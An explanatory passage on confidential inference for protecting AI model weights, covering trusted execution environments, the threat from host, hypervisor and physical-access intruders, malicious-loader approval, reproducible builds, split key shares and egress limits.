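An intruder with administrator rights on the host can stop the service or send prompts to the model, but can't read the weights if the trusted execution environment (TEE) is sound and up to date. In Anthropic's 2025 version, an intruder who controlled the hypervisor could probably read the weights.

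An intruder who controls a server's operating system is much more dangerous with physical access to the machine, because the TEE.fail attack requires both. A provider can separate the two by denying administrator rights to staff who enter the server room. This helps only if the key service releases keys only to processors on a fixed list, because a thief could otherwise use their own server, where they have both kinds of access.

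Confidential inference protects least against an intruder who can get malicious code approved. If the intruder gets an altered loader approved, the hardware measures it correctly, the key service finds the measurement on the approved list, and the loader receives the data key. LiteLLM's release process similarly signed a malicious package.

Developers can make it harder to get malicious code into the loader by keeping the loader small and having two parties build it separately from the same source code. If the results differ, someone may have tampered with one of the build systems. Comparing the builds does not detect malicious code in the source itself, so someone still has to review the source.

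If the key service accepts anything the build system has signed, an intruder only has to compromise the build system. Requiring a separate group to approve each new measurement means the intruder has to deceive that group as well. Anthropic was exploring a version in which other organisations check the code and run their own key services. If two of them each held a share of the data key, one careless approval would not release the weights. If a malicious loader did get the key, an egress limit enforced by separate hardware would still slow the theft.
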